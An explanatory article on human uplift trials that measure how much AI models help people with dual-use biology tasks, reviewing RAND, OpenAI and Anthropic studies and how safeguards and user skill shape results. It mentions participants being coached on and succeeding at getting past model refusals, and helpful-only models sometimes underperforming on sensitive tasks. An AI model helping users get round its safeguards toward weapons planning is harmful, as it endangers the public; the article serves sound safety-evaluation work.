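# AI model setup and participant skill in human uplift trials

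## What the AI group is given and how user skill enters the result

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task when they have access to an AI model. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and give both groups the same work. The control group can use the internet but no AI model, while the AI group gets a model, usually along with the internet. Graders score everyone by the same criteria. The uplift is the difference between the groups' scores, which shows how much access to the model improved performance compared with the internet alone. The models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many of the trials relevant to misuse concern biology. Some take place in a wet lab, where participants handle biological materials, and others are in silico, where participants work entirely on a computer.

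The word "uplift" implies a gain, but a trial may find no effect or a loss. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore prefers the neutral term "treatment effect", though people who work on AI policy mostly say "uplift".

### Why developers and governments run these trials

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers by itself, is a cheaper way to test a model than an uplift trial. The resulting standalone model scores have become less informative as models approach the top of the scale, and they do not account for the person using the model. A model may answer an expert's well-posed question correctly and still be of little use to a beginner who cannot pose it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that neither benchmarks nor red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, measures how much more a person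 can do with the model than with conventional tools.

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains Anthropic's reasons for running uplift trials. A quiz cannot show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice, so the company wanted to test real people on a task close to the feared scenario. It also wanted to compare the model with the internet, the easiest alternative for a malicious person. Such results inform release decisions. When Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons, it released the model with stricter protections than its predecessors had.

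Governments have their own reasons to want uplift trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that laws in New York and California require companies to report their safety evaluations publicly. These laws don't specifically require uplift trials, but a regulator who wants to know how a model affects its users, as well as how it scores on tests, has few other sources of causal evidence. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials, and seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt with worst-case misuse.

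### "Access to AI" is a bundle

The treatment in an uplift trial is harder to specify than a pill in a drug trial, because it includes everything the AI group has and the control group lacks: the model version, its safeguards, the tools connected to it, the interface, any training in how to use it, and the number of hours people have with it.

Two trials from 2025 show how different such bundles can be, even though both teams could truthfully write that their participants "had access to frontier LLMs". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The AI arm could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and switch between them at will, on laptops supplied by the research organization Active Site. Participants could use the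 models only during sessions, up to 39 of four hours each. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that gave novices a single tool connected to several companies' models. The team added Deep Research, a Google product that searches the web and writes long reports, and limited it to one request an hour. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

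Each part of the bundle can change the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, collects practitioners' experience of these effects. People with several models can use one to check another's work. Safeguards can lower performance by making a model refuse a question or give a harmless but useless answer. People use a tool more when it is easy and pleasant to use. Extra tools can also help, such as one that lets a participant send the model live video from the lab bench. Agentic tools let the model carry out steps itself, such as searching, running code or handling files, so that less depends on the participant.

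A poor interface can spoil a trial. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, participants communicated with the model by video, voice and text. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), this made some of the pilot's problems worse, because the interface was less refined than those of public products. If participants in the AI group struggle with the microphone, the trial will show a smaller uplift for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

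The number of hours participants spend with the model also matters because people learn as they go. Earlier research had found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that, according to a reanalysis, this conclusion is too pessimistic. If that is right, the same people using the same model would get different results in a two-hour session than over eight weeks of work.

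The bundle can also change during the trial. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the Active Site trial, and the AI arm received them. Claude Opus 4 was added to the trial by Zhang and colleagues about halfway through data collection. Other updates are less visible than a new release. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model the practitioner's team planned to study had begun to refuse far more often after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a change reaches the whole AI arm at once, the comparison with the control arm remains fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing system rather than of one model.

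A result therefore holds for one AI configuration and one group of people, and readers often cannot tell which. Another practitioner complained that developers' published reports omit basic details, such as whether participants had a day or a week. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that trials disclose which models and tools the AI group had, whether the models' safeguards were on, what training participants received, and how much experience with AI they already had.

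### Three setups behind one model name

Safeguards are the most confusing part of the bundle because they come in two layers. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. A safety classifier is a separate filter that screens the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. A developer can remove one layer and leave the other.

A helpful-only model is one that its developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, and it runs without a filter. Anthropic's trials on planning tasks used a helpful-only model or something close to one. The company gave participants Claude "with safeguards removed" to gauge the most the model could do.

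A refusal-trained model with its safety classifiers switched off can still refuse requests, because switching off the classifiers does not undo the training. Readers easily mistake such a model for a helpful-only one. Hong and colleagues report that the models in the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers, which does not establish that they had no other safeguards or were helpful-only.

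The AI group can also be given the public product, or safeguarded model, with its refusal training and any filters active, as in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. In that trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the safeguards. This figure is stronger evidence about outright refusals, which people notice, than about bland or incomplete answers, because a novice has no fuller answer to compare them with. Safeguards can also affect the standalone model score. On one of their benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero.

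Developers now sell versions of the same model with different safeguards as separate products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* adds that Fable has classifiers on top of the shared model. With the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the relevant safeguards on Mythos and offered it only to a small number of trusted partners. Two uplift trials, one with each member of such a pair, could reach opposite results on a biological task even though both tested the same underlying model.

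The setup also affects what a null result means. If participants with the public product do no better than the control arm, the model may be weak or its safeguards may be working, and researchers cannot tell which from the trial alone. Safeguards cannot explain a null result with a helpful-only model. Researchers disagree about which setup to use, and the choice depends on the question the trial is meant to answer, for reasons given in a later section.

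### Skill changes the size of the effect

AI proficiency is a person's skill at getting good work out of an AI model and judging what it returns. It includes basic knowledge, such as knowing that you can upload a photograph of your experiment and ask what went wrong. Some participants do not realize this, and in the Active Site trial 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. Proficiency also includes knowing when to stop asking the model. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that some participants rely on the model so heavily that they forget they can also use the internet.

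Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that someone uses to draw out what a model can do. Realized uplift is the improvement that a trial's participants obtained, and available uplift is the improvement that a skilled and determined user could obtain from the same model. When elicitation is poor, realized uplift falls below available uplift. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which is a sign of such a gap.

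In the strict sense, a confounder is a factor that influences both who receives the treatment and how well they do. People in the field call AI proficiency a confounder, and it would be one if participants chose whether to use AI, because skilled users would choose the AI arm and might well do better anyway. Random assignment makes a participant's arm independent of skill, so the two arms contain, on average, the same mix of skilled and unskilled people.

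Random assignment balances skill between the arms only on average, and a small trial can end up unbalanced by chance. Paskov and colleagues warn that skill may act as a confounder if it is unevenly spread within a study. Anthropic's first laboratory pilot had eight participants. In a trial of that size, if two people are skilled and a lottery puts four people in each arm, the chance that both skilled people land in the same arm is 30 in 70, or 43%. This is random error rather than bias. It shrinks as the trial grows, and a properly calculated margin of error allows for it. Researchers can also prevent it by measuring skill beforehand and randomizing the skilled and unskilled participants separately.

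Randomization can balance AI proficiency between the arms, but proficiency still affects the result. It helps determine how much people in the AI arm get from the model, and it has no such effect in the control arm, where there is no AI. Statisticians call such a factor an effect modifier, or moderator, because the size of the effect depends on it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists AI literacy (its term for AI proficiency) and expertise in the subject as the strongest moderators that researchers should expect.

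Some arithmetic shows how much can depend on this. Suppose that skilled users gain 30 points on a test from access to a certain model, and everyone else gains 5. If 20% of participants are skilled, the average uplift is

0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 5 = 6 + 4 = 10 points.

If 80% are skilled, it is

0.80 × 30 + 0.20 × 5 = 24 + 1 = 25 points.

Both trials use the same model and the same test. Both could be perfectly randomized, and both results could be correct. In general, if *p* is the share of participants who are skilled, the average uplift is 5 + 25*p* points, so every ten percentage points of skilled participants add 2.5 points of uplift.

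The average of 10 also describes no actual participant. The 30 matters more to someone worried about a capable attacker, but a trial that publishes only the average will not show it. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that studies often conflate two questions: how well people use AI for a task now, and how well they would do with the same model after a few years of getting better at using it. In the example, the second question is about what happens as *p* rises, so a trial with *p* at 20% answers only the first.

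### Where skill does confound

Random assignment protects only the comparison between the two arms of a single trial, so participant skill becomes a confounder in any comparison between groups that were not randomly assigned.

The most common case is a comparison between trials. Suppose the imaginary model has a successor that helps everyone more, with gains of 35 points for skilled users and 10 for the rest. If the successor is tested on a group that is 20% skilled, the average uplift is 15 points. The older model's average uplift was 25 points in a group that was 80% skilled. Anyone comparing the two averages would wrongly conclude that the newer model was less dangerous.

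*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists studies with 8, 10, 57 and 100 participants, including experts, students and novices. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical laboratory task, with an interval that included the possibility of no effect. Some participants in Zhang's trial had experience testing language models and writing prompts, while most in Hong's were undergraduates who had taken a short introductory course. But one trial was in silico and the other in a wet lab, and their safeguards also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap in results comes from skill.

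A fair comparison of models requires randomizing people between them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, piloted this on a programming task in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants drawn from one pool worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that the others reached in eight. Systematic differences between two sets of recruits cannot explain that result, although a more skilled pool might have produced a different ratio. A later section covers designs that isolate the user's own contribution.

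The effect of skill also gets mixed with the effect of the model when researchers train only the AI arm. Assignment is still random, so the difference between the arms is a real effect, but it is the combined effect of the model and the course. McCaslin and colleagues add that the course may teach some of the subject itself, for instance through biological examples, which would help participants even if the model did nothing. The remedy is to train both arms. Hong and colleagues gave every participant the same four-hour course before assignment and kept examples from the study out of it. A trial that trains both arms estimates uplift among people who have taken the course, who may be better at using AI than the public. A team that wants to know what trained attackers could do may reasonably study the model and the training together, provided that it reports the result as the effect of both.

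The last case is easy to miss because it arises inside a randomized trial. Analysts often split the AI arm into heavy and light users of the model and compare their success. Participants were randomly assigned to the AI arm, but they chose how much to use the model. Keen and well-organized people may use it more and succeed more for unrelated reasons, which would make the model look more helpful than it is. People who are stuck may also use it more, which would make it look less helpful.

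Hong and colleagues made this comparison for the cell culture task and found an odds ratio of 1.39 for success with heavier use (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), where 1 would mean no link. They take this as evidence that more use does not simply bring better results, and suggest that using the models well may require more skill at prompting than their participants had. The interval is too wide to settle much, since it includes both lower odds of success with heavier use and odds more than twice as high. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analyzed transcripts from the same trial and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which offers another explanation. Heavier users may have collected more wrong answers along with the right ones, and so ended up no further ahead than people who hardly used the models.

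## Public and research-only models in the 2024 RAND and OpenAI studies

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI published experiments on whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks, and neither reported a statistically significant effect. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) described RAND's exercise. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested the company's own GPT-4.

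Writers on biosecurity still cite the two studies together. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports both results in one sentence, without mentioning the refusals that RAND's teams met or the two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI used. The models date from 2023 and are several generations old, so the results provide little evidence of what current models can do. The setups are still instructive because the AI groups had very different access to models.

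| | RAND teams | OpenAI experts | OpenAI students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "LLM A" or "LLM B", both unnamed | Research-only GPT-4 | Standard GPT-4 |
| Safeguards | On | Trained to answer without refusing | On |
| Access | Custom chat window, plus the internet | Chat without browsing or code tools, plus the internet | Same as experts |
| Guidance on using AI | Two-page introduction | Training, practice time and live questions | Same as experts |
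| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours | Same as experts |
| Way of working | Teams of three | Alone | Alone |

### RAND's two models

The main part of the RAND exercise had 36 researchers in twelve teams. Each team played a group of malicious actors and wrote an attack plan for one of four fictional scenarios. For every scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had LLM A and one also had LLM B. RAND kept the models anonymous so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products, and disclosed only that both were available in summer 2023. Walsh (2024), who compared the two studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that policymakers cannot relate a result to a model's characteristics if they don't know which model was used.

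Both models kept their safeguards, but the teams had some preparation for dealing with them. The two-page introduction explained ordinary prompting and briefly covered getting past refusals. RAND also recommended that each team include someone with experience of language models, a strategist, and someone who knew biology.

That preparation did not help the LLM A teams much. In the chat logs, LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of its teams complained in their debriefs about refusals, mainly on biology but also on some operational matters. One team called it "hard to even use as a research assistant" and went back to Google. LLM B discussed attacks more readily, and one of its teams found the safeguards easy to get around. But teams still spent time working through its guardrails, collecting useful material in small pieces, and checking its answers. One LLM B team thought the model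 might have slowed it down overall.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological and operational scores into one measure of viability. The internet-only teams averaged 3.52. The LLM A teams averaged 3.64, or 0.12 higher (p = 0.87), and the LLM B teams averaged 2.96, or 0.56 lower (p = 0.25). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the model had no effect, and both values are well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

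With only four teams in each group, the averages are also very imprecise. The individual scores give 95% intervals of roughly −1.6 to +1.8 points for LLM A's effect and −1.6 to +0.5 for LLM B's. The data are therefore compatible with an improvement of more than a point from LLM A, which is large on a scale where no ordinary team scored above 5.11. Mouton and colleagues estimated that the smallest effect they could have detected was about one point, and that confirming the combined difference for both models, a loss of 0.22 points, would take ten times as many teams. By the usual rule that precision improves with the square root of the sample size, it would take closer to twenty times as many.

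LLM A refused more often than LLM B but had better scores, although the difference between the two models was not significant either. When a model refuses, people go back to the internet, so an AI team works much like a control team and its score moves toward the control group's. Mouton and colleagues think this probably explains LLM A's result. A wrong answer can lower a score more than a refusal if nobody checks it. One LLM B team reported that it had found the information it needed, then received the lowest score of the twelve. Inaccurate answers are only one possible explanation for LLM B's result.

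LLM A's teams scored 0.88 points above the controls on operational feasibility and 0.50 below them on biological feasibility. This pattern fits the complaints about refusals if the model refused biological questions most often. But both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.68), and it is not clear from the chat logs that the operational advantage came from the model.

### Three extra teams

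RAND also ran three smaller tests of the effect of experience, each with one extra team working on the third scenario. Two of these teams, one with each model, knew little about biology or language models. The third was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. RAND added it because the ordinary teams were having trouble getting useful help from the models.

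Among the teams with LLM B, the inexperienced team scored 1.25, the ordinary team 3.24, and the team with AI experience 5.24, the highest score of all fifteen teams. This four-point spread is about seven times the average difference that LLM B made. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model, and Walsh agreed.

The scores are poor evidence that AI proficiency made the difference, although that conclusion is plausible. The team with AI experience started and finished late. Only four experts scored its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A deduction of that size would have put the team behind the best LLM A team. The logs also showed that its skill at getting past refusals had not influenced its performance. The team did well mostly because it read the scientific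 literature carefully, which it could have done without a chatbot.

RAND also did not run an internet-only version of any of these three teams, so their scores don't measure uplift. The inexperienced teams may have done badly even though the model helped them, or because it misled them.

### OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus GPT-4, making four groups of 25. Everyone worked through five research tasks about creating biological threats. Graders scored the written answers without knowing who had used the model.

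The experts with AI access got the research-only model, a version of GPT-4 that answered biologically risky questions directly and was in effect a helpful-only model. The students got standard GPT-4, then available to developers as gpt-4-0613. The split was partly for security. OpenAI limited the unrestricted version to vetted experts, who worked under supervision at a secure site without their phones. OpenAI also regarded the unrestricted model as compensation for the experts' lack of practice with AI, since they wouldn't need to know how to get past refusals. About half the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did.

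Neither version could browse the web or run code, and OpenAI acknowledged that such tools could have made the models much more useful. All 100 participants, including controls, took the same training in using language models. They were advised to ask a model to work step by step, give evidence and indicate when it was unsure, and were warned about typical failures such as invented facts. They could then practice and ask staff questions.

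All but two participants finished within the five-hour limit, and the median participant needed only about three hours. However, an attacker could spend weeks revising a plan, as RAND's teams did.

Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness scores, which measured whether an answer included the necessary details, rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI tested each outcome on each task in each cohort, and none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. This correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to reduce the risk of mistaking a chance result for a real effect. With ten tests, for example, a p-value must be below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

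Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the correction for multiple comparisons was inappropriate. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and had asked it in advance. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Marcus added that failing to find an effect with 25 people per group does not show that there is none. He is right on both points. OpenAI also wrote that, when assessing a model's risks, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm.

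Another of Marcus's arguments is weaker. On all five tasks, more experts reached a high score with the model than without it, and he compared this to five coin tosses all coming up heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so a few unusually able people placed in the AI group by chance could have raised its results on every task. His most striking comparison, on one of the harder tasks, was four of 25 experts with the model against one of 25 without it.

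The completeness gains also call for some caution, because language models write long, detailed answers, while people who search the internet don't always write down everything they find. OpenAI could not tell how much of the gain came from better knowledge and how much from longer answers.

### Why the experts' larger gain cannot be credited to expertise

The experts gained 0.63 points more in accuracy than the students. Marcus took the results to mean that non-experts were not much of a worry but that experts did seem to be helped. There is good reason to expect experts to benefit more, since someone who knows the subject can ask sharper questions and notice bad answers. In a small sample of conversations, OpenAI found that the experts asked more detailed questions.

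But every expert with AI access had the research-only model and every student with AI access had the standard one. The two things varied together, so the study cannot separate them. Let *x* be the accuracy gain that the experts would have had from standard GPT-4. Then the gap between the cohorts splits into two parts:

0.88 − 0.25 = (0.88 − *x*) + (*x* − 0.25).

The first part is what the experts gained from having the research-only version instead of the standard one. The second is how much more experts would have gained than students with the same standard model. Nobody measured *x*, the gain experts would have had with the standard model. The whole gap came from the model version if *x* was 0.25, and from the difference between the cohorts if *x* was 0.88. If *x* was below 0.25, experts would have gained less than students from the same model.

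Random assignment does not help with this, because OpenAI randomized people to the model or the internet within each cohort but never randomized the model version. The gap between the two gains is also noisier than either gain. If the gains have equal standard errors, the gap's standard error is about 1.4 times as large.

It is hard to judge from OpenAI's counts how much the refusals mattered. A simple text search found refusals in 30 of the students' conversations, about 10%, and in three of the experts', about 1%. A second method, classification by GPT-4, found problems in 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. Both counts include some technical errors that looked like refusals in the records. Depending on the method, the students had ten times as many problems as the experts or fewer than twice as many. OpenAI also noticed that people with the standard model spent a non-trivial amount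 of time trying to get around its safeguards. Nearly everyone finished early, so the lost time may have mattered less than the missing answers.

The standard model still helped the students somewhat. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts with only the internet.

The two versions differed in more than refusals. The research-only model wrote longer lists (18 items against 10 in one example), included more figures and cited web pages more readily, though some of those pages did not exist. A longer list is more likely to include details that earn points for completeness. So even the part of the gap that came from the model version would not reflect the effect of refusals alone.

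Refusals may also hinder experts more than students. LLM A in the RAND study refused many of the detailed questions, the kind experts tend to ask. If GPT-4's safeguards worked the same way, they would hinder a biologist more than a student whose general questions the model answered. The benefit of removing refusals would then depend on the user's expertise, and researchers could not infer the students' benefit from the experts'.

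The students also had far more practice with language models. OpenAI found no link between prior use and accuracy, but it had few people in each category, and frequent use is only a rough guide to proficiency. OpenAI warned against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts, but its reason was that the students were older (median age 25) and better educated than it had intended.

Within months, OpenAI ran a trial with a better design, described in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The company randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o that did not refuse. Readers can therefore compare the two versions within one cohort and the two cohorts with one version, which the earlier study did not allow. OpenAI published the pass rates only in a chart, did not discuss either comparison, and rated the model's biological risk as low.

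A later blog post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, interprets the chart as showing that novices passed 20–30% of the time with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet passed 30–50% of the time. If that reading is right, GPT-4o helped novices a great deal, which would be evidence against the idea that only experts benefit. The post gives a single range for GPT-4o without separating the two versions, so its figures don't show how much removing the refusals helped.

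### What the results imply for someone who meets no refusals

RAND's null result applies to people using two safeguarded models from 2023. Mouton and colleagues' main conclusion was that planning a biological attack lay beyond the models' "capability frontier", but their explanation of LLM A's scores points to refusals instead. If the teams using LLM A matched the controls because the model would not answer, the result shows that the safeguards worked, at least against teams with modest preparation, but does not establish what the model knew.

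Mouton and colleagues' case is stronger for LLM B, which answered more freely but still did not lead to better plans. They also read all the logs and found nothing in the models' answers that gave a team a meaningful advantage over the internet. But the logs contain only the answers the models gave, and the answers they withheld could have been better or worse. RAND did not test a model without guardrails, which Mouton and colleagues listed as a limitation.

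OpenAI's result for students has the same limitation, because no group of students had the research-only version.

Only the experts' result, of the three, applies directly to a user who meets no refusals. The experts were trained biologists who worked alone for a few hours with a model that could not search or run code. Their result leans toward a modest gain and is compatible with a larger one. Even the modest gain might understate what a practiced user could have obtained, because few of the experts had much experience with AI, and some people in the AI groups never used the model.

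Neither study in January 2024 gave beginners a model that would not refuse, although a beginner who gets full answers is central to the fear that AI will put biological weapons within reach of more people. RAND may not have had access to such a model. Walsh noted that funding does not give a nonprofit or university access to unreleased or modified models like the one OpenAI used, and that a company testing its own model has an apparent conflict of interest. Developers later ran most of the trials that removed safeguards, while outside researchers continued to test public models. Novices using public models in 2025 did far better than the students had done with GPT-4.

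## Anthropic's trials with safeguards removed

By 2025, Anthropic was running trials in which beginners use a model that does not refuse, a kind of trial RAND and OpenAI had not run in January 2024. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. The cards describe enough trials to show how the setups changed from one model to the next, but they omit much about the participants.

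### Why Anthropic removes the safeguards

Anthropic's trials show the most that a model can do and help the company decide which safeguards the model needs. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, requires stronger protections for more dangerous models. A trial with those protections in place could not show what would happen if someone got past them or stole the model. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it judged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model.

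However, a helpful-only model does not always perform as well as the finished one. In 2025, Anthropic found that the final versions of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than the helpful-only versions on one automated virology task. The helpful-only Mythos 5 still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic suspected that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 had somewhat worse weaknesses than the released model, which modestly reduced its confidence in the assessment. Human trials also take a long time, so participants usually work with an earlier snapshot of the model. Anthropic did not directly compare the snapshot used in the Mythos 5 trials with the final model.

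The trials may therefore understate what the finished model could do without its safeguards.

### The trials and their participants

The table lists the trials and exercises in the cards for Claude Opus 4, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The details for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from the Mythos Preview card, which includes them for comparison. A critical failure is a mistake that would make the whole plan or procedure fail.

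| Model and task | People with AI | AI skill and training | Time | Result with AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, weapons acquisition plan | Group of 8–10 | Skill not reported; no guidance on tools | Up to 2 days | 42% | 25% |
| Opus 4, same task | Group of 8–10 | Same | Up to 2 days | 63% | 25% |
| Opus 4.5, virology protocol | 10 biologists | Not reported | 16 hours within 4 days | 5.6 critical failures | 11 people; no average in the text |
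| Opus 4.6, same task | 10 biologists | Not reported | 16 hours within 3 days | 6.6 critical failures | 6 people; no average in the text |
| Mythos Preview, same task | 12 biologists | Not reported | 16 hours within 3 days | 4.3 critical failures | Same 6 people |
| Mythos Preview, attack scenario | 10 biologists | Not reported | Up to 16 hours | No average published | None described |
| Mythos 5, attack scenario | 5 teams of three | One AI "power-user" per team | Not reported | Teams reported moderate to high uplift | None described |
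| Mythos 5, chemical scenario | 7 chemists | Not reported | Not reported | Mostly moderate uplift; no scores | 3 chemists; no scores |
| Mythos 5, crop disease | 6 biologists, each with an AI expert | AI expert in every team | 16 hours | Rankings only | None described |
| Mythos 5.1, crop disease | 5 biologists, each with an AI expert | AI expert in every team | 16 hours | Rankings only | None described |

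Anthropic had also run a wet lab pilot in 2024. Eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to improve their results. The company did not specify which version of Claude it used or whether the safeguards were on.

### Planning trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4

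In the planning trials, participants drafted a plan for a hypothetical attacker to acquire a biological weapon. Both groups could use any software. The AI group also had Claude with its safeguards removed, including its Research tool and an extended thinking mode that gave it longer to reason. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

Anthropic measured uplift in these trials as the ratio of the AI group's average score to the control group's, which was 2.53 with Opus 4 and 1.70 with Sonnet 4. The company had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Even so, Anthropic considered the result close enough that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections.

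The ratio depends heavily on the score of a small control group. If the controls had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's 63% would have given a ratio of 2.8, exactly at the lower limit. That 2.5-point change is well within the published margin of 13 points either way on the control score, though the card does not specify whether its margins are standard deviations, standard errors or confidence intervals. The upper limit was impossible to reach, because with the controls at 25%, a perfect score in the AI group would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it meant the difference between the scores.

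The 21-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 may exaggerate the difference between the finished models, because Sonnet 4's participants used an early snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final version.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet went through the same trial in the previous round of testing. Deloitte later updated its rubric, and the model's uplift under the updated version was 1.53x. Using the same rubric for old and new plans removes one reason the scores might differ, but it cannot correct for differences between the people who wrote the plans.

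Anthropic recruited the AI group, whom it called novices, through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. It did not report how much experience they had with AI, and they received no guidance or hints on using the tools. Some may have made full use of the Research tool while others used Claude like a search engine. The conditions were favorable to the model in that its safeguards were removed, but not in that participants had to work out the tools for themselves. The 63% is what a group of unknown AI proficiency achieved, and practiced users might have scored higher with the same model.

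### When a newer model appears to do worse

For the virology trials, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs or similar training but no background in weapons or biodefense. The participants each wrote a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, previously published procedure. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable, and no group's average was close to that.

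Participants with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, those with the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and those with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Fewer failures are better, so taken at face value, Opus 4.6 was less useful than Opus 4.5.

Chance could easily account for this. Anthropic published the best score in the Opus 4.6 group, which was two critical failures, or 4.6 below the group's average. When one person in a group of ten is that far from the average, the standard deviation must be at least

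4.6 × √10 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.6 failures.

The standard error of the group's average is then at least 1.6 ÷ √10, or about 0.5. Even if everyone in the Opus 4.5 group had performed identically, the one-failure gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would be no more than about two standard errors. Participants' results always vary, so the real margin of error was wider, and with groups this small the difference cannot have been statistically significant.

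Both groups had 16 hours, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread them over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three. Anthropic mentioned this as a possible reason for some of the differences. An extra day might help someone who gets stuck and returns with a fresh idea, but nobody measured its effect.

The participants were different people, and the card contains no information about their skill with AI. If the Opus 4.5 group was more skilled, it could have had the better average even if the newer model was better.

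The model setups may also have differed. The card labels the Mythos Preview version as helpful-only but doesn't label either Opus model that way. If Opus 4.6 refused some requests, participants in its group may have missed information or lost time.

Finally, Opus 4.6 may really have been worse at this task. Newer models do not improve on everything, and their answers may leave out details that a rubric rewards. On an automated virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and the older Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earned points on the rubric, and did not regard it as a loss of relevant ability. Something similar could have happened between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the averages don't show whether it did.

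Each model's own control group would provide a better basis for comparison. If *A* is the average number of critical failures in the Opus 4.5 trial's control group and *B* is the average in the later one, the reductions associated with the two models are

*A* − 5.6 and *B* − 6.6.

Opus 4.6 would have the larger uplift if *B* was more than one failure higher than *A*. In that case the later participants would have been weaker, or had a harder time, with or without AI. The card's text gives neither average, and *B* would be imprecise anyway because the later control group had only six people.

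Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 is larger, at 2.3 failures, and the two groups had the same time limits. Anthropic wrote that the Mythos Preview group did better "on average" than the Opus 4.6 group, but used "significantly" only for the Mythos Preview group's lead over the controls. The possible difference in safeguards also affects this comparison. Anthropic does not explain in the card how it assigned people to the two models.

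Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a participant. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols biologists wrote with the same model. The small difference means little, because the model had more tools when working alone and made only five attempts. But if the biologists had regularly caught the model's mistakes, their protocols should have been clearly better than its own. By this measure, the PhD biologists seem to have added very little to the model's work.

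### Adding AI experts and losing the control group

By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that getting a model's best scientific work usually took substantial expertise in both science and language models, and often repeated attempts. When users steered the model badly, its capabilities "rapidly diminished". Anthropic had reported almost nothing about AI proficiency in its earlier trials.

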